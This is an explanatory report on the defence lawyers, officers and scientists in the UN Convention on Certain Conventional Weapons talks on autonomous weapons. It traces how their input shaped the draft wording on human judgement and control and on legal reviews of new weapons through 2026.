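# Military and legal advisers in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

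## Who are the military and legal advisers, and what is their part in the talks?

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. Since 2014, states have discussed whether and how to restrict such weapons, mostly in Geneva and under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the Convention, or CCW). Diplomats lead most of the delegations, which also include defence-ministry lawyers, serving officers, policy officials and weapons scientists. In this report, an adviser is anyone who joins a delegation to supply such military, legal or technical expertise.

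### The Convention and the expert group

The Convention is a framework treaty, with general provisions in its main text and five protocols that each deal with a particular type of weapon or its effects, such as landmines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing he gave in New York in 2025 as chair of the Geneva talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch counted 128 parties and stressed that they include all the major military powers. By contrast, the United States, Russia and China have not joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

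In 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Three such meetings took place, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and their reports went to the parties' regular meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running overview of the process. At the end of 2016 the parties set up a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group, or GGE), which first met in November 2017. Its "governmental experts" speak for their governments, not as independent specialists. Every party may attend, as may states outside the Convention, international organisations and campaign groups.

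Since 2024 the expert group has had the task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This means it drafts the parts of a possible agreement and leaves open whether the agreement would be binding. The mandate, which UNODA (the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs) reprints on its page for the 2025 sessions, ends with "bringing in expertise on legal, military, and technological aspects", so the parties themselves wanted advisers at the talks.

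The law at issue is mainly international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

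All of this takes judgement, often with poor information and little time, so a generalist can easily make mistakes in drafting. Someone who has never planned or cleared a strike may see no harm in a sentence that limits the types of target a system may engage, but that sentence could rule out a missile-defence system that a navy already has at sea. In den Bosch named the treatment of existing defensive systems as one of the controversial points in his own draft.

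### How a session runs

The expert group now meets twice a year, for a week each time. Before each meeting, the chair circulates a text, and states can submit working papers setting out a national or joint position. States submitted seven working papers in 2025. Two had eleven sponsors each, and the sponsors of one included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, the Republic of Korea and Australia.

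In the sessions, delegations make general statements and then work through the text. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on Thursday 3 September 2026, illustrates the drafting stage. That morning the chair sent round a revised draft of the final report, explained his changes, and suspended the meeting until 12:30 so that delegations could read it. He then asked for first reactions, a few points each. He planned to go through the draft paragraph by paragraph in the afternoon, but held back four linked paragraphs, on which delegations disagreed most, for an informal meeting that evening.

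Much of the argument was over single words. The chair had deleted one paragraph. Some delegations could not accept "shall" in it, because the word implies treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Without a legal adviser, a delegation would struggle to follow such a dispute, let alone settle it by Friday.

A good deal of this happens in informal meetings, which outsiders see little of. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained at the time that recording and live streaming stopped when the expert group switched to an informal format in 2022.

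Consensus means that a decision passes only if no party objects. Any single country can therefore block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, points out. Countries can also block procedural decisions. Russia held up basic ones for two days in 2022, which is why the session became informal. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that Russia also held up procedure at the parties' annual meeting in November 2024, when it would confirm the rules of procedure only in return for restrictions on observers.

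An objector can also weaken a text. In November 2026 the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which reviewed the whole treaty, considered a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva that a clear majority had backed the proposal early in the week. (He writes for Lex International, which wants such a treaty.) Russia refused the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 on Saturday morning the text read "elaborate" instead.

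However, states can join a consensus without being enthusiastic about the text. On that Thursday in September, the Republic of Korea was ready to accept the chair's text as it stood, though it would have preferred some points handled differently, and Austria called it a minimum basis for moving forward. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript from the following week, the expert group adopted its final report by consensus.

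The consensus rule gives advisers more influence than they would have under majority voting. If a lawyer in one defence ministry thinks a phrase is unworkable and persuades the head of delegation to hold out against it, the phrase is dropped for every country.

### Who came in 2019

UNODA's official *List of participants* (2019) gives each delegate's name and usually their post. It is the best single source on who the advisers are.

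Some were lawyers from defence ministries and armed forces. Karl Chang was an Associate General Counsel at the US Department of Defense, and Paula Marshall was Deputy Legal Counsel there. Israel brought Dvir Saar, a legal adviser in the Israel Defense Forces, and Ram Raviv from the legal adviser's office in the defence ministry. Such lawyers work for the institution that would have to use the weapon and be accountable for its use.

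Foreign-ministry lawyers tend to worry about treaty language, and about whether a sentence agreed in Geneva will later cause trouble for the state in another forum. One of them, Josh Dorosin, Deputy Legal Adviser at the State Department, led the US delegation. His two alternates were Charles Trumbull, another State Department lawyer, and Shawn Steene, a "Senior Force Planner" at the Department of Defense. Steene is an example of a policy official, who works on what forces the country should have and on what terms it should use them.

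Officers of the same rank could have different roles in the talks. The United Kingdom sent two lieutenant colonels. David Walker worked on conventional weapons policy in the Ministry of Defence's arms-control centre and served as alternate head of the delegation, while Michael Culver held a legal post in the ministry's centre for doctrine and concepts. Other officers live in Geneva and cover every disarmament meeting there, as Colonel Adolf Brückler did for Austria and Colonel Bruno Paulus for Germany.

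The scientists came mostly from state laboratories. The UK had two scientific advisers from its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, India had Meetul Kumar from its defence research organisation, and Canada had the defence scientist Simon Monckton. A few states drew on universities. Estonia's four delegates were three diplomats and Rain Liivoja, an academic lawyer listed as an adviser to the Estonian Ministry of Defence.

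The table counts anyone whose post was in a defence ministry, the armed forces or a state defence agency as a defence member. It leaves out officers posted to the diplomatic missions in Geneva, and it counts people who appear twice, such as the American Daniel Coe, only once.

| State | Members | Defence members | Their posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 | two lieutenant colonels, four from defence science |
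| Sweden | 9 | 5 | two officers, three from the defence research agency |
| India | 8 | 4 | a brigadier, two ministry directors, a scientist |
| France | 15 | 7 | four from the general staff, two from the legal directorate, one policy official |
| Israel | 7 | 3 | two lawyers, one arms-control and export official |
| China | 5 | 2 | one from the defence ministry, one from the defence-industry agency |
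| United States | 14 | 5 | two lawyers, three policy officials and planners |
| Australia | 12 | 4 | a naval commander in a legal post, three arms-control officials |
| Estonia | 4 | 1 | a ministry adviser |
| Russia | 16 | 3 | two from the defence ministry, one from the service for military technical cooperation |
| Costa Rica | 2 | 0 | none |

Among these states, Russia had the largest delegation and the smallest share of defence delegates apart from Costa Rica, which had none. Nine of Russia's sixteen delegates came from the foreign ministry, two of them as interpreters, and two more came from the ministry for industry and trade. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has no officers to send, so its lack of defence delegates is little indication of how seriously it took the subject. Qatar was at the other extreme, with four of its five delegates from the defence ministry and none from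 its foreign ministry or its mission in Geneva.

The list merges the March and August sessions, so the fourteen Americans may never all have been in the room together. The Dutch researcher Merel Ekelhof appears twice, in her country's delegation and among the staff of the UN's disarmament research institute. Because the table counts people by employer, it treats a director from India's foreign ministry as a civilian, although the director held the rank of commander. Counting by employer particularly understates American legal strength, because six of the fourteen US delegates had legal titles but only two of those six worked for the Department of Defense. By September 2026 the United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, according to a *Washington Post* investigation reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua by 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*.

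By contrast, a later list shows few defence officials. UNODA's *List of participants* (2025), which covers the parties' annual meeting that November, names six delegates from China and one from India, none of them from a defence body, and five from Israel, including one defence official. But ministries had little reason to fly in their lawyers, because the meeting was not a drafting session. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, a bulletin from a disarmament group.

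Ilan Itav of Israel's defence ministry, Stoyan Karastoyanov of Bulgaria's and Dirk Naessens of Belgium's are on the 2025 list and also attended in 2019. By 2025 Naessens had risen from major to lieutenant colonel, and all three delegations had a new head. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit a common pattern in arms control, where ambassadors rotate every few years and specialists at home keep working on the same subject.

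### Instructions from home, and work in the room

Delegates work from instructions. Governments seldom publish these or explain how they reached them, and practice varies, so this account is based on how multilateral diplomacy usually works. The foreign ministry normally leads. It sends the chair's draft to the other ministries concerned, above all defence. Lawyers there compare the draft with the law as their state understands it, while planners and scientists compare it with the weapons in service or on order. The ministries then settle their differences and tell the delegation which wording to support, which to accept if others insist, and which to refuse. Some states have to consult more ministries than others. Algeria's 2019 delegation included people from the ministries of defence, justice and higher education.

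This takes time, and the schedule does not always allow enough. UNODA's page for 2026 shows that the chair circulated his draft report on 7 July for a session that opened on 31 August, so capitals had nearly eight weeks. Delegations had only a morning to consider the revised draft of 3 September. A head of delegation whose instructions do not cover a new phrase can call the capital, reserve the country's position, or risk responding without instructions. If the delegation includes someone from the defence ministry, part of that consultation can happen on the spot, which is not possible for a delegation of two diplomats.

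A delegation can also cite its instructions to resist pressure to agree. At the Review Conference in November 2026, the Russian head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing agreement to "negotiations" of any kind. Løvold, who heard this in the corridors, adds that other delegates suspected a bargaining tactic. The account is hearsay, but the difficulty is real because delegates cannot check what another government has told its delegation.

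During the session, advisers do most of their work away from the microphone. They read each new version for changes with legal or military effect, draft replacement wording for the head of delegation to propose, and sound out their counterparts from other countries in the breaks and at the evening meetings. Delegations' statements show signs of this work. On 3 September Switzerland said it might return with "technical adjustments" for legal clarity, and wanted to be sure that the text neither weakened nor reinterpreted existing obligations. The United Kingdom asked that the text be "legally and operationally sound", the first a test for a lawyer and the second for an officer. The UN's disarmament research institute also ran four early-morning workshops during that session, in which delegates worked through battlefield scenarios and the legal questions they raise.

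It is much harder to establish what each adviser did in a given case. The transcripts identify speakers only by country. A list of participants places Chang and Steene in the US delegation, but it does not show whether either of them drafted a given statement, or whether the Pentagon's or the State Department's position prevailed in Washington beforehand. Crediting an individual requires a source that names them, such as a signed article or a meeting record that identifies the speaker.

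## How did the advisers shape the wording on human control?

Almost every delegation accepts that people must answer for decisions to use force, but they disagree on how to word this. Delegates have had three similar phrases to choose from. One came from the Pentagon, one came from campaigners, and the third is the chair's compromise, which shares words with both.

### Three phrases

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It later spelled out what such control involves: a predictable and reliable weapon, a user who knows how it works and what is in the area, and a chance for someone to intervene in time. A commander would fail that standard by sending loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) over a town for six hours with no idea what they might strike. The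 phrase alone does not settle whether a commander who confines the munitions to one stretch of road for ten minutes, but cannot recall them, has enough control.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise such judgment over the use of force. A commander can do so in advance by choosing the weapon, place, time and rules of engagement, and nobody has to approve each target. The appropriate level varies with the weapon and its use, and the directive does not specify it.

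Den Bosch's drafts use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper that the chair submitted on it, and Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates were still debating what the phrase meant that September. The best guide to its content is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, dated 18 December. Under that draft, the people responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also be able to switch it off in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. A commander could do much of this before launch. The draft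 leaves open who decides what the context requires, and how much control a commander still needs after exercising careful judgement.

### From the Pentagon to Geneva

In April 2015 Michael Meier, a State Department lawyer, delivered the US opening statement at the second informal meeting of experts. He said the United States preferred to talk about "appropriate levels of human judgment" because people influence what a weapon does throughout its development and use, not only when it engages a target. The statement shows the United States adopting a Pentagon policy phrase as a negotiating position. It isn't evidence of Meier's personal influence, because he was speaking for his government and the phrase was already more than two years old.

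In a later statement, the US argued for the word "judgment" with an example. An operator might control every function of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgment, because they only press a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike.

The directive covers even autonomous weapons that no operator can override, but some descriptions make it sound stricter than it is. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by the outside scholars Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, says that commanders and operators must in practice be able to override a weapon when necessary.

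By 2026 the US delegation was resisting the word "control" altogether. At the March session it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, and many delegations objected that this was too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Varella's organisation campaigns for a ban, but Mako and Al-Thani, who are more sympathetic to the US, report the same wording.

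The change is larger than it looks, because "good faith" and "care" describe how a person decides, while "control" describes what that person can make the weapon do or stop it from doing. A conscientious officer who studies the intelligence before launching a system has shown good faith and care, even if nobody can limit what the system does an hour later.

### The American arguments and the replies

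The United States mainly argues that existing law is enough, since the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already require human judgement. Charles Trumbull of the State Department made a similar case under his own name in *Autonomous Weapons* (2020), a law review article on how existing law can regulate future weapons. The article is evidence of his views, but not that he wrote the delegation's statements.

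Varella records two replies. Pakistan said in March 2026 that what should matter is whether the safeguards can deal with this century's problems, not whether a word already appears in humanitarian law. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes that law, wanted the text to clarify how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and to add specific measures.

The Americans are right that the treaties contain no general rule requiring human control over weapons. But the expert group's task was to formulate elements of a possible instrument, and it would have had little to do if it could only repeat the law. The US objection is stronger against sentences that pass off a new standard as an old one. It is unclear whether the December draft does this. Its statement that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that weapons comply with international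 law could be read as practical advice or as a claim about what the law already demands.

The United States also argues that no single threshold can suit every weapon. In Mako and Al-Thani's example, a system that shoots down drones in a high-threat area may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition in a city. This seems plainly true, but it is a poor argument against a phrase that begins with "context-appropriate", which already allows for such differences. Mako and Al-Thani warn that a rigid rule could force operators to run weapons manually at all times, but the December draft would have let commanders set many of the limits in advance.

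Some of the draft's measures were less flexible. One said that states should restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", which, read literally, rules out using them against enemy soldiers. The measure said only "should", but a defence ministry that planned to use such weapons against infantry would still have had good reason to oppose it.

Events in Gaza count against relying on flexibility. According to the Lieber Institute piece, Israeli operators often spent barely twenty seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked as a target, and frequently just approved the recommendation. Lavender only recommends targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon, and Israeli rules differed greatly from American doctrine. But if human judgement can become a formality even when a person approves each target, a standard that sets no minimum offers little protection when no approval is required.

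The United States insists that responsibility always stays with commanders, operators and the people who design or approve a system. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation answered that the text had to keep the concept of human control to establish who is legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon leads to a war crime. This reply is strong because criminal liability usually depends on what someone intended or knew, and a court would struggle to convict a commander for an attack that nobody could have foreseen.

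All this stems from a military worry that limits would handicap American forces against enemies who ignore them. A treaty would bind every state that joined it, but that does little to reassure a planner who expects the other side to cheat or stay out.

### Where other governments stood

The United Kingdom has been closer to the compromise than one might expect of a US ally. Its 2022 defence policy on AI already ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But "involvement" is a looser word than "control", and in September 2026 the British delegation praised the chair's draft for its "careful language" without asking for anything stronger.

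In 2022, several European states, including France and Germany, proposed to rule out weapons that operate wholly outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. Switzerland judged the September draft by the same two-tier approach. France could accept that draft as it stood. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would find the text hard to accept if others weakened it further.

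Russia has long argued that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. India also prefers something closer to guidelines than a treaty, but its objections in September were narrower. It considered the paragraphs on the human element "in a good shape" but wanted more work on the practical measures that followed. It also wanted more work on the verbs, so that they would not prejudge whether the instrument was binding.

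China's approach depends on a narrow definition of autonomous weapons. In 2018 it proposed to count only systems that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would restrict them little. In September 2026 China told the meeting that it had made concessions, apparently on lethality (the automatic transcript has "salinity"), and that some of its concerns remained unanswered.

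### The closed session in September 2026

On Thursday 3 September, Russia called the revised draft a step in the right direction but said it had not yet studied the new wording. The US delegation thought the draft was a sufficient basis for moving on and described its remaining concerns as technical. It wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly anything that was not a legal principle. According to the United Nations transcript, Den Bosch replied that as a lawyer he agreed, but added "pas trop de zèle" (not too much zeal).

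A diplomat told Le Poidevin (2026) that the US position had hardened over six months. In the Reuters report *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin also wrote that Washington had formally approached at least six countries about the draft, and that delegations were still arguing over "lethality" and the section on human judgement and control.

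The *Washington Post* reconstructed the end of the talks on 26 September from documents and three people familiar with the talks. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays the Post's account that American and Russian diplomats worked through the document for roughly fifteen hours, with the cameras off, and removed a series of safeguards. 谭 adds that campaigners had to leave the room and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The ten or so lawyers on each side mattered most at this stage, because a delegation of two cannot check a new sentence against its country's treaties while the room is already discussing the next one.

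The group reached consensus late that night. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reported that Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots complained that states had "substantially diluted" three years of work in the last hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the group's report fell short of the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

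| Version | Wording on the human role | What it would ask of a commander |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Use judgement, be able to limit the weapon's effects, and have regard for ethics |
| US proposal, March 2026 | "good faith human judgement and care" | Decide honestly and carefully, with no separate duty of control |
| Report adopted on 4 September 2026 | Duties to consider ethics and to verify targets removed, according to NV | Comply with existing law, with fewer listed safeguards |

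### Checking the deletions

Of the words reportedly deleted, "predictable" and "reliable" are absent from the December draft, so they were added or restored during 2026. They were in the text on 3 September, because Peru welcomed the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability that afternoon. Chile already regretted that "explainable" had not been kept alongside them.

The wording on ethics was older. Under the December text, states were already to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" as part of operating weapons under a responsible chain of command.

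The reported rule that people must verify targets before a strike is harder to match to the December draft. The closest passage calls for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly about the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A commander could make that assessment once, before launch. A duty to verify every target would go much further and come close to banning autonomous weapons as most states define them. Either the draft had become stricter by September, or the newspaper's summary is stricter than the text.

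Neither government has explained the deletions. The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not respond to the *Post*. The closest the United States has come to giving a reason is its 3 September statement about legal accuracy. That partly explains the deletions, since "predictable" and "reliable" are not established terms of humanitarian law. But the December draft had already described its technical safeguards as steps that states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". If that wording was still there in September, accuracy alone cannot explain the cuts. The United States may have worried that recommendations accepted in 2026 would later become treaty obligations.

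The adopted report also describes the weapons it covers in new terms. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the requirement that a system be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". This makes lethality part of the description, whereas the December draft had specified only that non-lethal use did not exclude a weapon. The description also became wider in one respect, because the weapon and its components need only be "operating together", and no longer "functionally integrated". Sari thinks it could therefore cover parts of a loose network of sensors. It would then be harder to say whose judgement or control counts.

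### The directive under revision

In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. By late September the government had not published a new version, according to 谭, who also notes that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble those dropped in Geneva. The American negotiators were therefore resisting international language close to the Pentagon's own rules. Until the new text appears, it is possible either that they wanted to keep such rules national, where Washington can change them alone, or that they expected a looser directive.

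The revision also matters for contracts with AI companies. Varella quotes a clause in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon that bars using its system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The directive's standard is human judgment rather than human control, so it is already unclear how much the clause forbids, and a weaker directive could reduce what it forbids.

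## How did legal reviews of new weapons enter the proposed rules?

Legal reviews had a firmer basis in existing law than human control did, because most states already have a duty to carry them out. Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

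More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia, China and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are not. But the US Department of Defense began reviewing weapons in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, and its policy still requires a legal review before it acquires a weapon. Directive 3000.09 adds reviews specific to autonomous weapons. Although it is not a party, the United States has other reasons to review weapons. It rejected the Protocol mainly over its treatment of liberation movements and irregular fighters, and it still has to obey customary law and the weapons treaties it has joined. Finding a legal problem in a prototype is also much cheaper than finding it after the missiles have been built.

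### How a review works

Procedures vary, but reviewers mostly ask the same questions. They first ask what targets the weapon is meant for, where it will be used and who will use it. They need only assess the uses that the military intends or can reasonably expect, not every possible misuse. Then they check for specific bans. A blinding laser or a chemical shell fails at once if the state has joined the treaty that bans it.

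A weapon that no treaty names can still be illegal under general rules. The law prohibits weapons that cause injury or suffering beyond what their military purpose requires. It also prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. Some states also consider human rights law, but others do not, according to a briefing paper for delegates by the campaign group Article 36 (2016).

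A legal review of a rifle is quick because the soldier picks the target. An autonomous weapon does part of the targeting itself, so the lawyer reviewing it depends on engineers for test evidence of how well it does this, and where. In its statement *Second Session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), Sri Lanka said a review would need, among other things, technical, medical, legal and operational expertise. It also asked reviewers to consider malfunctions, cyber-attacks and programming errors.

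The words "some or all circumstances" allow a reviewer to approve a weapon with conditions, which must then reach its users through manuals, training and rules of engagement. If the weapon is later changed significantly, it must be reviewed again.

### An invented example

A hypothetical munition circles over an area and attacks armoured vehicles without further human input. It recognises vehicles far better in desert tests than in towns. All the figures below are made up.

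| | Open desert | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles present | 20 | 5 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 10 | 200 |
| Share of armoured vehicles it recognises | 95% | 80% |
| Share of civilian vehicles it mistakes for armour | 1% | 10% |
| Armoured vehicles it would select, on average | 19 | 4 |
| Civilian vehicles it would select, on average | 0.1 | 20 |

In the desert, the munition would select one civilian vehicle for every 190 armoured ones. In the town, five out of every six vehicles it selected would be civilian, partly because it recognises vehicles less accurately there. Even if engineers brought the town error rates down to the desert level, the munition would select two civilian vehicles for roughly every five armoured ones, because towns are full of civilian traffic.

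The reviewer could approve the weapon for open desert and forbid autonomous attacks within five kilometres of any built-up area, rather than reject it. They could also cap the flight time and the number of attacks, require a check for civilian traffic shortly before launch, and make an operator confirm each target in a town. The commander would still have to apply the law at the time of an attack, even in the desert, because a refugee convoy could be crossing it.

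Suppose the manufacturer then sends a software update that improves recognition in towns. Retraining the software on street scenes can also change how it performs on sand, so the reviewer can no longer rely on the old desert results and needs new tests in both places. Continued learning is even harder to review, because a munition that adjusts itself in the field may attack with software that no reviewer has examined. One answer is to freeze the software between reviews. The *Rolling text* of December 2025, from the GGE on LAWS, addresses part of the problem. Under it, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning.

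The example also explains why delegates spent so long on the wording of the testing requirement in September 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had urged states to keep a requirement to test in "realistic and variable" environments. By 2 September, the proposed rules no longer included the word "variable". According to a United Nations transcript, Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, objected that a state could then test a weapon in a narrow range of places unlike those where it would use it. Australia wanted "realistic" restored. The United Kingdom proposed requiring simulations only "when necessary", arguing that a state might establish a weapon's performance by other means.

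Campaigners doubted that simulations would settle much. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement from the March session, Lauren Barnard argued that simulations indicate only how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. That seems too strong, since repeated tests can give error rates for complex systems too. But those rates hold only for conditions like the ones tested, and the munition may meet different conditions in use.

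### What defence lawyers brought to the talks

States were describing their review procedures before the expert group existed. The campaign group Article 36 reported that by the spring of 2016 six states had outlined their procedures in the Geneva discussions, and several had backed the idea of exchanging them. The same year, the British defence ministry's centre for doctrine and concepts published an account of the UK's review procedure. Serving lawyers from all three armed services carry out the reviews at the centre, where Lieutenant Colonel Culver, a British delegate in 2019, held his legal post. The ministry does not publish the results of the reviews.

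The Netherlands and Switzerland raised the subject at the expert group's first session, in November 2017, in a joint working paper called *Weapons Review Mechanisms*, which named no individual authors. They wanted more states to carry out reviews and to share, voluntarily, how they do it. The proposal was easy to support because it required almost nothing of states that already had a review procedure. Campaigners had already welcomed more openness of this kind, but warned against treating it as a substitute for agreed limits.

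Australia went into more detail. Its 2018 paper described the Australian review process, and its 2019 paper made that process part of a wider "system of control", which runs from design and testing through legal review and training to targeting procedures and evaluation after use. On this view, people control a weapon through all of these layers together, and looking only at the moment of attack is a mistake. This suited governments that did not want a human to have to approve every target.

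Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), a report on the March 2019 session, records one speaker's view that Article 36 reviews were necessary but not enough. The speaker argued that commanders would find it increasingly hard to understand their systems and to judge whether using them was lawful in a given context.

The Australian Defence Force's Directorate of Operations and International Law then convened an expert meeting in Sydney in March 2023 and another in April 2024. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that Colonel Damian Copeland chaired the second meeting and that experts from eight states attended. (Liivoja is the academic lawyer who came to Geneva with Estonia in 2019.) Participants compared national practice and discussed shared definitions, the role of industry, and how lawyers should work with other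 specialists. Australia reported on the meetings to the expert group in a working paper that UNODA dates to 23 August 2024.

A third meeting, organised with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, took place in Geneva on 10 and 11 March 2025. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that government experts again spent the first day presenting their national practices. The institute was one of the two bodies behind the Utrecht statement on testing in September 2026, so by then people involved in these meetings were proposing treaty-style wording at the UN talks. As observers they could not block anything, but they knew the subject better than most delegations.

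The group was narrow, though. The eight states in 2024 were Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia, China, India and Israel were absent, and Wolf and colleagues call the participants "like-minded". Sharing practice can build confidence between states, but these eight had little reason to fear one another's weapons.

### Would reviews be enough?

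Some governments have suggested that there would be little need for new rules if every state reviewed its weapons properly. The simplest objection is that few do. In 2016 the campaign group Article 36 put the number of states known to have a review process at fewer than thirty, and Wolf and colleagues still found the practice "far from universal" in 2024. The total may matter less than whether the states that build or buy autonomous weapons review them, but nobody knows whether all the likely developers do. Poorer states can learn from richer ones, but expertise costs money. Sri Lanka supported reviews but warned that sophisticated weapons would need frequent ones, which would take considerable staff and funds.

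Secrecy is a harder problem, because states need not publish their reviews or even disclose that one has taken place. Defence lawyers answer that publishing test data would show an enemy what a weapon can and cannot do, and that states can share their methods without sharing results. This is fair, but an outsider could learn from the methods only that a country has a serious procedure, not whether the vehicle-hunting munition deserved to pass.

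Each state also reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the result. The campaigners found no good evidence that reviews had ever stopped a problematic weapon. Defenders can say that a lawyer who joins a project early gets the design changed, so few weapons have to be refused. That is plausible, but secrecy makes it about as hard to confirm as the criticism. They can also point out that the law of armed conflict relies on self-judgement throughout, as when a commander decides whether an attack is proportionate. But a lenient review can have wider effects than a bad decision about one attack, because it can put thousands of weapons into service.

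The objection that reviews cannot settle where the law should draw a line seems decisive. No rule of international law specifies the error rate at which a munition becomes indiscriminate, or how much human control it needs, so two honest reviewers could reach opposite results on the same data. Blinding lasers are a good precedent. In 1988 lawyers at the US Army's headquarters, applying the law as they understood it, concluded that using lasers against enemy personnel was lawful, even though they could blind. The law changed seven years later, when the Convention's parties negotiated a ban on lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.

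Reviews would still be useful under a treaty, because somebody in each defence ministry would have to apply its rules on autonomous weapons to actual hardware. Australia itself presents the review as one of several layers in its scheme. In 2016, the campaigners quoted the ICRC as saying that the fundamental questions could not be left "solely" to national reviews.

### From "must" to "should" and back

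Guiding Principle E, one of the eleven adopted in 2019, almost copies Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. For any new weapon, a determination "must be made" whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The principle opens by referring to states' obligations under international law, so a state that is not party to the Protocol could accept it without taking on a new duty. It does not mention modified weapons or the sharing of practice.

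In later years, delegations tried to add to this without weakening it. In May 2023 Sri Lanka insisted that the text be no weaker than Article 36, and backed Swiss and Irish requests to delete the words "seek to" from the passage on reviews.

The December 2025 rolling text was broader than Principle E but weaker, saying only that states "should" conduct reviews. It encouraged them to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial confidentiality. The Dutch, Swiss and Australian papers had called for such exchanges, though others had suggested the idea by 2015. The draft also called for a review of any change with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. It presented all these measures as steps to take "in addition to their legal obligations", even though parties to the Protocol were already obliged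 to conduct reviews. Stop Killer Robots asked for the removal of that phrase and of "significant", which it considered too permissive.

By 2 September 2026 the word "must" was back, tied to each state's legal obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, delegations that afternoon argued mostly about the separate clause on modified weapons. Some wanted to delete it or merge it with the clause on new weapons, while Ukraine, Spain, Peru and Panama defended it. Ukraine also rejected the idea that the paragraph would impose Article 36 on states outside the Protocol, noting that some non-parties have effective review procedures while some parties have none. It saw reviews as an "emerging standard" of international law.

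The British delegation wanted the first sentence closer to Principle E, and saw the paragraph's real value in the exchange of practice. It also asked for the test to be whether a change had a "material" impact, because weapons reviewers were more familiar with that term. Mozambique preferred "material" too. The next morning the chair told delegates that he now used "material" throughout because "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript. Reviewers' vocabulary can rarely be traced into the draft this closely, though it is not known which British adviser suggested the term. The chair had also amended the review paragraph to allow for varying national obligations, and had kept its subparagraphs.

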